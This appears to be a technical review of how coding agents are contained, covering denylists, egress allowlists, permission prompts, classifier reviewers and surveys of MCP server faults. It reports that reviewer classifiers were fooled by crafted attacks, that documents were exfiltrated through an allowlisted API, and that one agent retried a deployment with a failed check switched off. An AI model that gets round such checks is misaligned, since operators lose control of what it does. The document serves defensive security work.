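Another explanation is that list authors deliberately leave out versatile commands because ordinary work needs them. Commands that can perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that can perform only one. Chen and Lin treat this as confirmation, but a command that can do more things is relevant to more lists, so it would get past more of them even if nobody had left it out on purpose.

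They rejected the idea that denylist authors miss commands whose abilities are hidden. Among commands whose short community-written help page mentions the operation, 40.1% got past at least one denylist, compared with 5.7% of the others. But most of the others probably can't perform the operation at all, so the comparison is weak evidence about why authors overlooked the ones that can.

How to repair a denylist depends on why it is incomplete. If the people who write it don't know the missing commands, a shared catalogue would help, at least until the next software updates. If they leave commands out because developers need them, a longer list would block the work the agent is there to do.

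### From an incomplete list to actual harm

Chen and Lin did not run any agents against these lists, so their results don't show how often a real agent uses a command that a list has missed. They assume an attacker who can dictate the agent's commands and has read the list, which is fair for public projects, where the list is stored with the code. Their results are much less relevant to a merely careless agent, which will mostly write the common commands that list authors remember to deny.

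They also had to guess what each list's author wanted. If a list blocks one command that deletes a certain kind of file, they assume it was meant to prevent all deletion of such files. Some authors will have wanted that, but others may have wanted only to stop a familiar mistake, and a list that stops that mistake still counts as incomplete.

The study leaves out network operations because testing them would have required simulated servers. It therefore gives no figure for denylists meant to stop an agent from sending data out, which is many operators' main worry. It also covers only one Debian system; a stripped-down container would have fewer programs to consider, and a developer's laptop may have many more.

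Vendors' own lists can be incomplete too. Claude Code has an auto mode, in which a classifier (an AI model that judges each proposed action) replaces most permission prompts. On entering this mode, Claude Code sets aside any user allow rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, so that the classifier checks the commands those rules would have allowed. It recognises such rules from a built-in list. Chen and Lin found gaps in the list and reported them to Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already acknowledged that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". A gap in this list does harm in fewer cases than a gap in an ordinary denylist, because the user must also have written a broad allow rule for one of the missing programs. The command then runs without being checked by the classifier.

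### Why asking the user does not close the gap

If a command gets past the denylist and no allow rule matches it, the agent should stop and ask a person whether to run it. On paper, the ask-list therefore gives that person the chance to block commands that the denylist misses.

In practice, users nearly always approve the actions on an ask-list. Chen and Lin base their view of denylists on the 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code. They argue that at this rate the ask-list works almost like an allowlist, so protection depends mainly on the denylist. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 97%.

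A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless and a perfectly attentive user would approve those too. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, but users have more to disagree with in a plan than in a single command.

An experiment in the same report gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had a product decision to justify. The testers also weren't working on their own code and risked nothing, so people may be more careful with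 their own machines. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes didn't change.

Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that after enough repeated prompts, people stop reading them carefully.

Users also remove permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users within OpenAI allowed every command that starts a particular programming language, which in effect allows any program written in it. It also reports that users approve commands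 without fully understanding the consequences, through fatigue or lack of expertise. If a broad allow rule covers a harmful command that the denylist misses, the command runs without a prompt.

Vendors have responded by having a model review commands in place of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In the experiment with the testers, its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. A classifier can assess what a command would do, so it doesn't depend on exact wording as a denylist does. But when the evaluation group Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who is the less reliable reviewer, even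 though the agent has repeatedly tried actions the classifier flagged as dangerous.

OpenAI's equivalent reviews only the actions that would leave Codex's sandbox, and it approves about 99% of them. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands, and they don't expect systems of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees. Putting a model in the ask step makes a gap in the denylist less likely to cause harm, but the assumption that the denylist is complete is still false.

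### The case for denylists

Denylists are still worth having as protection against mistakes. Slides on agent permissions from UT Austin call patterns that deny command text "guardrails against accidents". An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake will probably use the usual command for deleting folders, which most people writing a denylist block first. The kinds of gaps Chen and Lin counted matter much less in such cases, because nobody is searching for them.

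A typical denylist takes a few minutes to write, and a project can keep it with its code so that every developer gets the same rules. Comparing text needs no call to a model, and the same command always gets the same result. A short list also rarely blocks legitimate work, since it refuses only a few named things. An allowlist, which follows the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, has to anticipate everything the agent will legitimately need.

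A denylist can also catch mistakes that a classifier is prone to. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that an earlier version of its classifier had let through, it found that in most cases the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. A deny rule applies whether or not the user has consented, so it would have stopped any of those commands that were on the list. Claude Code applies its deny rules before the classifier, and an operator can use both.

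The argument from accidents weakens when an agent tries to work around a refusal. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent whose deployment failed a preliminary check and which then retried with the check turned off. The agent had no hostile purpose and was trying to finish its task. An agent that responds to a deny rule in the same way will look for another command with the same effect, so the number of gaps in the denylist matters even without an attacker.

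In 2025, Cursor removed the denylist from its editor's auto-run feature, which runs commands without asking. Cursor's *Changelog* for version 1.3 describes the change as "Improved security by removing denylist (in favor of allowlists) for auto-run". A build of that version mentioned in positron's forum post *Executes commands without permission* dates from 23 July 2025. A denylist has the least backup in auto-run, because commands missing from the list run without a prompt. Cursor's *Permissions*, which documents its command-line agent, still includes deny rules and suggests one against destructive file removal.

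The editor has since added another way to block calls. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends a mode, available since May 2026, that runs shell commands in a sandbox where possible and sends other calls that aren't on the allowlist to a classifier. Users can write block instructions in plain English, such as one requiring approval for every command that changes a certain kind of resource. They don't have to list the commands that could have this effect, but the classifier has to recognise it, and Cursor warns that the classifier can allow a call the user would have blocked.

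## Allowlists: what they grant and how they compare

Whoever writes an allowlist doesn't have to foresee every harmful command or website, which is the main reason to prefer one to a denylist. But an allowlist makes its own environment assumption, that everything reachable through a permitted entry behaves as the allowlist's writer expects.

### What an entry permits

Operators usually write egress allowlists by domain name, and most services behind those names do many things. A code-hosting site, for example, lets visitors download files, but it also lets account holders upload files, post comments and publish pages. An operator who lists the site for its downloads permits all of this, unless another control inspects the contents of requests.

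Write D for the domains on the list and F(d, t) for the functions that domain d offers at time t. The list then permits:

G(t) = the union of F(d, t) over every d in D

The operator chooses D, but the owners of the services choose F and can change it at any time. If a listed service adds file sharing next month, every allowlist that names the service will permit file sharing too. The text of the list stays the same, so a reviewer who compares it with last year's version will see no change. The containment guarantee holds only if every function in G(t) is harmless for as long as the list is in use.

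An allowlist of domains blocks an agent's requests to unlisted domains, but it allows any function later added to a listed one. Lists of permitted commands have the same weakness, as the broad allow rules of some Codex users showed.

Better checking of destinations doesn't solve this. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Nour Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a system for testing coding agents that may try to cheat. Its proxy refuses a listed name that leads to an internal address, and it refuses a connection that names a different host when encryption begins. These checks stop an agent from disguising one destination as another. But the proxy checks only where a connection goes, not what it carries, so a listed domain still opens the whole service. None of the frameworks the paper compares, including SplitBench, fully prevents an agent from misusing a listed service.

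The misuse can look like ordinary work. In some evaluations, agents that had to repair a program installed a newer release that already contained the fix. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents got past network controls through a package mirror they had permission to use.

### Data leaving through an approved domain

Claude Cowork uploaded a user's documents to an attacker through Anthropic's own API, which was on the egress proxy's allowlist. That API serves all of Anthropic's customers, and the request carried a credential for the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the request because it checked only the destination, not whose account the request used.

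Anthropic kept the domain on the list and added a proxy inside the agent's virtual machine that passes requests to the API only if they carry the session's own token. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch content on the agent's behalf. Anthropic's servers could not have checked the token themselves, because requests from Cowork look the same as any other customer's and only the virtual machine has the information about which token belongs to the session. A proxy inside the machine is presumably easier for an agent to interfere with than one outside it, so the fix also depends on the agent not taking control of the machine.

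The engineers had thought of the allowlist as a destination filter, but concluded that it is better understood as "a capability grant". For each entry, a reviewer therefore needs to know what someone could do through that domain, using any account. It isn't enough to trust the domain's owner, which in this case was Anthropic itself.

An operator can narrow the grant by checking requests as well as destinations. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that reads each request inside the encrypted connection and applies rules about its host, path and method. In that project's machine-learning environments, agents can download packages and pretrained models but not datasets from a model-sharing site. A list of domains can't separate models from datasets if the same host serves both. The drawback of request-level checks, as Nour Houlamy and colleagues point out,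 is that the proxy has to inspect encrypted traffic. A rule about paths also doesn't check which account a request uses, so it would not necessarily have prevented the Cowork case.

The length of an allowlist is a poor measure of how much access it grants. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, limits its operations agents to three destinations, which are a model provider's API and two that belong to messaging services. The paper presents the list as the control that breaks known routes for stealing data, because an agent can no longer reach arbitrary mail servers or web addresses. This helps, but messaging services carry information to other people, so the protection also depends on which accounts and channels the agent can use there.

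### The browser's allowlist for scripts

Websites adopted allowlists of hosts long before AI agents did, and researchers have measured the results. Content Security Policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a website sends to the browser along with a page. Its best-known rule lists the hosts from which the page may load scripts. This is meant to limit the damage from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker exploits a flaw in a page to run their own script in a visitor's browser. If the attacker's host isn't on the list, the browser should refuse the script.

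In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and their colleagues at Google searched a Google index of about 106 billion pages and found Content Security Policies on more than 1.6 million hosts. Many sites used identical policies, so only 26,011 were distinct. The researchers then checked automatically whether an attacker could get past each one.

| Policies | Number | Gave no real protection against injected scripts | Listed at least one unsafe host |
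|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% | 75.81% |
| Enforced policies meant to restrict scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% | 79.17% |
| Strict policies within that group | 2,437 | 51.05% | 41.65% |

Most of the 94.72% comes from a setting that permits inline scripts, which are scripts written directly into the page, so the figure is not a failure rate for allowlists. An attacker who can add text to a page can usually add an inline script, so the list of hosts gives little protection. Of the enforced policies meant to restrict scripts, 87.63% had this setting without the safeguard that makes it harmless.

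The strict policies are better evidence about allowlists because they exclude that setting and any entries that permit every host. The people who wrote them had made a serious effort, yet about two in five of the policies listed a host that an attacker could use to run a script. The true share is probably higher, since the automated checks looked for only a few kinds of unsafe content.

Most of the unsafe hosts were popular and reputable. Of the 15 hosts that policies listed most often, many of them run by Google or Yandex, any one of 12 was enough to defeat a policy outright. Either of two more was enough if the policy also had another common weak setting. The researchers found no problem with the remaining one. The features responsible were ordinary ones, such as data services and shared code libraries, that did no harm on the hosts themselves and became a weakness only when another site's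 policy named the host. The host's owner might never have heard of CSP and had no reason to change anything. These policies depended on the convention that popular hosts serve only safe scripts, which nobody had asked the hosts to follow.

Fixing the most popular hosts would have helped little. Ten of them were enough to defeat 68% of all the policies, but if those ten had removed the unsafe features, the remaining hosts would still have defeated 66%. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the longest listed 512. Very short lists were much safer than long ones, as expected when a single unsafe host can defeat a policy.

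CSP also lets an author restrict an entry to one path on a host. Authors can't rely on this restriction, because browsers skip the path check in some cases to protect privacy. Anyone who narrows an agent's allowlist by path should therefore confirm that the proxy checks the path of every request.

A list can also become unsafe after it is written. *Complex Security Policy*, by Roth, Barron and colleagues, used the Internet Archive to follow the policies of 10,000 highly ranked sites over time. It found that attackers could defeat even lists that looked secure if a listed domain had expired or been mistyped. Anyone who registers such a domain gets the permission the list grants it.

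The CSP percentages don't carry over to egress allowlists, because CSP controls which code a browser can load and an egress allowlist controls which hosts an agent can contact. But both assume that the listed hosts are safe, and CSP shows that many careful policy authors can be wrong about hosts that almost everyone trusts.

### What replaced lists of hosts

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody could keep a list of hosts secure for a complex application, and recommended nonces instead. A nonce is a random value, used once, that the site puts in its policy and on each of its own scripts. The browser runs a script only if the values match. An attacker who adds a script to the page can't guess the nonce, so the browser blocks the script whichever host it comes from.

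Scripts often load other scripts, which don't carry the nonce, so the researchers proposed a keyword, strict-dynamic, that extends trust from a script with a valid nonce to the scripts it loads. Browsers that support the keyword ignore the list of hosts.

The paper's case study was Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. Google gave it an allowlist in February 2015 and had to make five major changes to the list that year as the application and its libraries changed. The list grew to 15 long paths but still included at least one that was unsafe. After switching to nonces and strict-dynamic, the developers made no further changes before the paper appeared.

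Like a nonce-based policy, Anthropic's repair requires a secret that belongs to the legitimate session or page, so a trusted address alone is no longer enough. An allowlist can still be useful alongside the secret. Anthropic kept its own, and a website can send two policies, one with nonces and one with hosts, so that a script has to satisfy both. With strict-dynamic alone, an attacker who can change the address from which a trusted script loads another script can make the browser run any script. A list of hosts would limit where that script could come from.

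Nonces have replaced host lists much more in expert advice than in practice. The *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 *Web Almanac*, an annual survey of the web, found CSP on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Most of those sites use it for other purposes, such as upgrading connections to encrypted ones or controlling which sites may embed their pages. Three-quarters of the policies are no longer than 86 characters, which leaves little room for a list of hosts.

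Among policies with script rules, about 92% had the setting that allows inline scripts, about 20% used nonces and about 10% used strict-dynamic. In the 2016 study, only 0.92% used nonces. The share of policies that actually allowed inline scripts was somewhat lower than 92%, because browsers ignore the setting in some policies, including those that combine a nonce with strict-dynamic.

Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* has newer figures from a crawl on 13 June 2026. Of 819,002 sites that responded, 170,057 had a policy. The inline setting appeared in 46.8% of those policies, nonces in 24.7% and strict-dynamic in 1.6%. Report URI sampled different sites and counted every policy, including those with no script rules, so its percentages don't show a change since the *Almanac*. In both sources, the weak inline setting is still common and strict-dynamic is rare.

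Report URI says site owners keep the inline setting because removing it safely requires knowing every inline script on every page, and a mistake breaks the site. This explanation is plausible, though the company sells tools that collect this information and so has an interest in promoting it. An operator who wants to shorten an agent's allowlist has the same difficulty, because someone must first find out which entries the agent's work depends on.

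### What an allowlist costs

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much security restrictions reduce what coding agents can do. They ran 12 combinations of a model and an agent program on 89 command-line tasks under three conditions. The open condition gave agents administrator rights and unrestricted network access. The middle condition removed only the administrator rights. The strictest condition also made most of the file system read-only, tightened privileges further and limited network access to 205 domains, a list adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web.

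Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all combinations, and the average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The study did not test the allowlist separately, so these figures measure the effect of the whole policy.

The middle condition gives some idea of how much of the loss in success rate came from the allowlist. On the 82 tasks that remained possible under the strictest policy, the average success rate was 72.5% in the open condition, 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% under the full policy. Most of the loss therefore occurred while the network was still open, and the allowlist and the other added restrictions together removed a further 1.8 points.

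The restrictions had a larger effect on spending. For 32 of those tasks, the policy broke the benchmark's own solution but left another one possible. Compared with the open condition, completing these tasks cost 1.75 times as much when agents lost only their administrator rights and 2.59 times as much under the full policy. The researchers read 200 runs of two tasks closely and found that the extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data.

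Agents also ran into the allowlist more often than any other restriction. Davidovich and colleagues had complete records for 2,051 runs under the strictest policy. Network controls refused at least one request in 500 of them, compared with 283 runs for privilege limits and 158 for file limits. Those 500 runs averaged 10.5 network refusals each. The agents were not told the policy in advance, and the proxy refused requests without giving a reason. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* gives a reason so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. An explanation might also have prevented some of the repeated attempts in the Davidovich runs.

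The benchmark's own solutions needed the network for 36 of the tasks and used 30 domains, only nine of which were on the 205-domain list. The researchers deliberately left out the other 21 to avoid fitting the list to the test, but an operator who saw the same refusals would probably have added them. The missing domains alone made only one task impossible, because listed hosts offered an equivalent for everything else, so it is worth checking for an equivalent on a listed host before adding a domain. The result also shows that an agent can obtain a lot through a list of this size.

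Vendors offer preset lists partly to save operators this work. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take "some trial and error" and offers its list of common dependencies as a shortcut. Besides package registries, the list includes google.com, microsoft.com and azure.com, whose owners offer far more than packages. OpenAI also promises to keep updating the list as developers' tools change, so both D and F can change without any decision by the operator. The presets in *Avalon-M1* are narrower. Each covers one registry or family of packages, so a project that uses only Python need not permit the registries for other languages.

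Allowlists tend to grow through routine administration. Copilot's warnings about blocked requests, for instance, show an administrator which address to add, but not everything else that the address would permit. GitHub also combines an organisation's list with each repository's own list, and a repository's administrators can't delete the organisation's entries. Unneeded entries tend to stay because they cause no noticeable trouble, whereas removing a domain that the work still needs causes an obvious failure.

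Some upkeep is purely technical. The design in *Caging the Agents* enforces its allowlist at the network level. Large services regularly change the numeric addresses behind their names, so the operator has to keep updating the rules or use software that follows the names. Developers also need temporary exceptions, which somebody has to remember to withdraw. Ordinary updates can also cause refusals if a program restricted to a list of system calls (requests to the operating system's kernel) starts using one that isn't on the list.

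Two features of the proxy in *Avalon-M1* reduce the pressure to permit too much. A sandbox can have one policy while it installs software and a stricter one once the agent starts. The proxy closes every connection made under the old policy before the new one takes effect, so a connection can't outlast the policy that allowed it. The proxy also has an audit mode, which records what a policy would refuse without refusing anything, so an operator can learn which destinations the work needs before enforcing the list.

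Audit mode offers no protection while it is on, and people may forget to switch to enforcement. CSP has a similar mode, which 9.96% of the policies in the 2016 study were using. The share was higher for DMARC, a system that tells mail services what to do with forged email. Report URI found that 51.4% of sites with a DMARC record were only monitoring.

### Allowlists and denylists compared

| | Allowlist | Denylist |
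|---|---|---|
| What must be true | Everything reachable through a permitted entry is harmless, now and later | The list covers every way to cause the unwanted effect, now and later |
| When something new appears | It refuses a new destination or command, but permits a new function of a listed one | It permits anything new that no rule matches |
| How errors show themselves | A missing entry blocks work, so somebody complains; an entry that permits too much usually goes unnoticed | A missing entry usually goes unnoticed until harm occurs; a rule that is too broad blocks work |
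| Who bears the upkeep | The operator, whenever the work changes or a listed service does; the vendor, for a preset list | The operator, whenever an update or a new package adds another way to cause the effect |
| Evidence on gaps | Weichselbaum and colleagues: 41.65% of strict browser policies listed an unsafe host | Chen and Lin: 69.0–98.6% of command lists were incomplete, depending on the operation |
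| Evidence on lost work | Davidovich and colleagues: 7.1 to 18.3 points of success, for a policy that included an allowlist | No comparable measurement |

The published studies measure different things, so their results can't be used to rank allowlists against denylists by failure rate. Chen and Lin looked for missing file commands, while Weichselbaum and colleagues asked whether an attacker could run a script in a browser. Davidovich and colleagues measured lost work, not security, and compared restricted agents with unrestricted ones, not with agents under a denylist. Comparing 41.65% with 69.0% therefore doesn't show that allowlists fail less often.

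A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests both kinds of list on the same tasks. Such a study would need to give the same agents the same work and attacks under each kind of list, then count the harm that got through and the legitimate work the list blocked. It would also have to run for several months, because a one-day test can't show what happens when the listed services or installed software change.

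Until someone runs that study, the case for allowlists is that an operator can check what they permit. An operator with a dozen permitted domains can find out what each service offers, decide which functions matter and repeat the review on a schedule. The operator of a denylist would have to review everything that isn't on the list. This advantage shrinks as the allowlist grows, and an operator who adopts a preset of 71 or 205 domains has probably not reviewed most of them.

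## How often tool servers are misconfigured or change without notice

An agent connected to a tool server can normally use every tool the server offers, and its operator usually knows those tools only by their descriptions. In 2026, several researchers measured how often servers' settings and descriptions were wrong and how often they changed. Their main rates ranged from under 5% to over 90%, largely because they counted different faults in different groups of servers.

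These faults affect a containment guarantee in different ways. An exposed setting, such as a missing check on who is calling, leaves a server open even if nobody exploits it. A wrong description misleads the agent and its operator about what a tool's code does. A changed description may be accurate both before and after the change, but whoever approved the tool read only the old version. Counts of these three faults can't be used to determine how often actual harm, such as stolen records, occurs.

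Some researchers studied the official MCP registry, a public catalogue in which each entry gives a server's name, a short description, and either the package to install or the address of a remote server. Others scanned the internet for servers that respond, which also finds servers never meant to be public. Neither method can find servers that companies run behind firewalls.

Many servers listed in the registry don't work. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly selected 400 servers from those that install as JavaScript packages and run on the user's machine, and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs. Only 195 (48.8%) responded properly. Another 150 failed to start, and 53 needed credentials. Some of the failed servers might have started on a second attempt, but percentages based on all registry entries still count many servers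 that no agent could use.

### Servers that ask for no credentials

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,973 live MCP servers. The researchers found 28,715 candidate addresses through two search engines that index internet-connected machines, then sent each address the message that opens an MCP session. Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without requiring a credential. The researchers also checked 100 of the live servers by hand and found that 99 were real MCP servers.

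They counted network addresses, not organisations. When they later examined 1,118 of the servers more closely, they set aside 387 as duplicates or extra copies of the same deployment. If open servers are duplicated more or less often than protected ones, the share of distinct services without authentication differs from 40.55%.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for the same fault in source code. Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026 and scanned it for 31 textual patterns in eight classes of weakness. One class, unauthenticated exposure, includes code that switches authentication off, accepts connections from any network or accepts requests from any website's scripts. Patterns in this class matched code in 9.57% of the scanned servers.

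Kraishan then judged 294 of the scanner's findings by hand. Only 56% were real, and this varied widely between classes. For unauthenticated exposure it was 71%, which lowers the estimate from 9.57% to 6.83%. For command injection, a flaw that lets a caller run commands on the server, it was 17%, which lowers the estimate from 1.06% to 0.18%. The same correction lowers the share of servers with any high-severity finding from 11.14% to about 7.6%. In the detailed results, one scanned server in nine has a high-severity finding of any kind before correction, but Kraishan's conclusion gives that figure as the share with an unauthenticated surface.

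These corrections rest on one person's judgement of 42 findings per class. They also remove the scanner's false alarms without adding the problems it missed, so Kraishan treats the corrected figures as lower bounds. Kraishan didn't run any servers, so a match shows only that the code contains a risky setting. The person who deploys the server may have changed that setting or put another control in front of the server.

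For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) collected candidates from eleven sources, confirmed 640 running servers over four scans in July 2026, and ran active security tests on 414 of them. The paper reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way for a user to give a program limited access to an account. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but some of them used fixed tokens or keys instead. In the one scan that counted servers whose tools needed no credential, 106 of 464 (22.8%) fit that description. Padilla also excluded from the active tests any server that answered with an authentication error, so the 414 under-represent better-protected servers.

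| What the researchers counted | Share | Among | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a pattern that suggests unauthenticated exposure | 9.57% | 14,353 registry servers with available code | Kraishan |
| The same, after correction for false alarms | 6.83% | The same servers | Kraishan |
| Live servers whose tools need no credential | 22.8% | 464 servers from one scan | Padilla |
| Live servers that offer tools without authentication | 40.55% | 7,973 servers | Zhou and colleagues |
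| Live servers without OAuth | 91.8% | 414 actively tested servers | Padilla |

Someone could cite any of these figures as the share of MCP servers without proper authentication. To interpret one, a reader needs to know which fault the researchers counted, which servers they included in the total, and how many of the reported faults were real. Checking for false alarms is especially important with automated scanners. Afsar cites a large study of running servers in which manual checks confirmed fewer than half of a sample of scanner alerts.

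An older, peer-reviewed study of browser policies by Weichselbaum and colleagues (2016) also found a high rate of faults, so high rates are not unique to tool servers. But that study counted a different fault in a different kind of system, so it can't show whether tool servers are better or worse run than ordinary websites.

Operators should check each server, however many GitHub stars it has. Kraishan reported the lowest rate of high-severity findings, 7.51%, among the tenth of servers with the most stars. But the highest rate, 18.57%, was in the second-lowest tenth, and the groups in between showed no steady trend. Popular projects also tend to have more code, which gives the scanner more to match.

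### From an exposed setting to actual harm

Zhou and colleagues inspected a random selection of the servers without authentication. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer-management system, from which anyone who connected could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The exposure was serious, but the researchers don't report that anyone else had taken the records. They also don't give the size of the selection, so we can't calculate a rate from this one case.

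Authentication can also be present but faulty. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. In 96.6% of the servers, the flaws concerned dynamic client registration, which lets a new program register itself with the server automatically. Many of the flaws could expose private data or let an attacker take over an account. The researchers selected the 119 from 2,428 servers that used OAuth, keeping only those that supported automatic registration and that they could test from outside, so the result doesn't show that every OAuth server is flawed.

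Padilla's 68 reported vulnerabilities are stronger evidence of possible harm than a pattern in source code, because Padilla checked each one by hand. They include flaws that let an outsider query a database or make a server contact its cloud provider's internal services. Padilla worked alone, though, and had not yet measured how often the testing software raises false alarms. The software's counts by category, such as 38 servers with signs of command injection, are therefore much less certain than the 68.

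Padilla also counted 687 tools on the 640 confirmed servers that were advertised as able to run shell commands without authentication. The count depends partly on the tools' names and descriptions. An operator whose agent uses its own server of this kind can't assume that only approved clients act through it. An outsider can change files or data that the agent will later trust, without touching the agent's sandbox.

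None of these studies counts successful attacks. An operator can use them to decide what to inspect first, but not to estimate the yearly chance of a loss.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether tools' code matches their descriptions. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers in an earlier collection. For each tool, their software gathered the code that runs when an agent calls it. They then used a language model to compare the code with the description twice, once looking for agreement and once for a mismatch. If the two answers conflicted, a third query decided between them.

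The software flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, or 9.93% of the total. The rate was 11.20% among the 17,030 tools that had a description to compare; the other 2,170 had none. The software found at least one inconsistent tool in each of 775 servers, or 35.00% of servers.

Shi and colleagues report that their method finds 97.46% of inconsistent tools, but this figure depends on how they built the test. They labelled 200 tools that the software had judged inconsistent, finding eight false alarms, and 200 that it had judged consistent, finding five missed cases. In the full set, the software judged about eight times as many tools consistent as inconsistent, so misses matter more. If the same 2.5% error rate holds for the 15,123 tools judged consistent, the software missed about 380 inconsistent ones. Removing the false alarms and adding the misses gives roughly 2,200 inconsistent tools, or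 13% of those with descriptions. Five misses are too few for a precise correction, but they suggest that 9.93% is an underestimate.

Many of these mismatches don't threaten a containment guarantee. In the most common kind, 35.4% of cases, the description overstates what the code can do, which usually makes a task fail. Undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending information to an outside service, were the main fault in 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools (2.5% of all those extracted). One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an external service.

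The categories are only a rough guide to danger, because an exaggerated description can also hide a missing safeguard. One tool was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but its code placed the order immediately. An operator who relied on that description would have left approval to the tool, and orders would have been placed without it.

Shi and colleagues compared tools' code with their names, input formats and written descriptions. They did not compare it with the read-only and destructive hints in tool annotations, so their rate doesn't measure how often those hints are wrong. In Afsar's random sample, 58.8% of the tools had no annotations, so an agent's client often has only the description to rely on.

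### From one tool to many

An agent usually has several tools, and the operator wants to know the chance that at least one has a misleading description. Let p be the chance that a single tool is inconsistent and n the number of tools. A tool is consistent with probability 1 − p. If the tools' faults are independent, all n are consistent with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

P(at least one inconsistent tool) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

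With the rate of 9.93% from Shi and colleagues, ten tools give 1 − 0.9007^10, or about 65%. Twenty give about 88%.

Data from the same study can be used to test the independence assumption. Its 19,200 tools belong to 2,214 servers, an average of 8.67 per server. If every server had that many tools and their faults were independent, about 60% of servers would have at least one inconsistent tool, but the observed share was 35%.

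Part of the gap arises because servers differ in size. If every server had 8.5 tools, the formula would give 59%. If half had one tool and half had 16, the average would still be 8.5, but the small servers would have a 9.9% chance of a fault and the large ones an 81% chance, so only about 46% of servers would be affected. The share is lower because extra tools on a server that probably already has a fault add little to the number of affected servers. Real servers vary even more in size. Those that started in Afsar's sample had a median of 8 tools, a mean of about 14 and a maximum of 300.

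A tool also seems more likely to be inconsistent if other tools on its server are. One developer or team usually writes all of a server's descriptions, often from the same template, and may repeat the same mistake. Shi and colleagues found that 183 servers, 8.27% of the total, contained 60.30% of the inconsistent tools, though some of these may be large servers. They also found that, on servers with several inconsistent tools, 66.01% of those tools had the server's most common type of fault. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when a server has only two inconsistent tools, the most common type always accounts for at least half. Clustering is still likely, but these figures don't show how much it contributes to the concentration of inconsistent tools in those 183 servers.

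The expected number of inconsistent tools is n × p whether or not the faults are independent, so ten tools chosen at random from the whole set contain about one on average. The chance of at least one inconsistent tool lies between p, if the faults always occur together, and n × p, if they never do. For ten tools, that range is 9.93% to 99.3%, too wide to be of much use. The 65% estimate assumes independence, so it is reasonable for ten tools from ten unrelated servers but not for ten tools from the same server.

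An operator who connects whole servers should start from the server-level rate, which already includes the effects of size and clustering within each server. Three servers chosen at random would have about a 73% chance of containing at least one inconsistent tool (1 − 0.65^3). This assumes that the servers are independent, which may not hold if they share an author, and that they resemble the Python servers in the study. A company that has compared its own tools with their code should use its own results instead.

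### Descriptions and addresses that change

A server may change what it advertises after passing inspection. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 4,547 (51.09%) had changed their description, packages or remote address, and 40.58% had done so silently. Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes.

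The "silent" group includes every server whose description was rewritten, even if only to correct a spelling or make a sentence clearer. These servers make up 3,242 of the roughly 3,600 in the group. Despite the word "silent", the figure therefore measures how often an approved description goes out of date, not how often a publisher hides something.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, recorded the registry 120 times over 88.6 days, ending in late July 2026, and saw 19,099 different servers. Only 8.6% of them had their description rewritten. Most of the apparent disagreement between this result and the census disappears when both use all servers as the denominator.

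| | Kraishan | Bharti |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About eleven months of version history | 88.6 days of repeated observation |
| Servers in the registry data | 21,643 | 19,099 |
| Servers behind the headline rate | 8,900 with more than one version | All servers |
| Rewrote their description | 36.43% | 8.6% |
| The same, as a share of all servers | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Changed any field the study tracked | 51.09%, or 21.0% of all servers | 24.8% |

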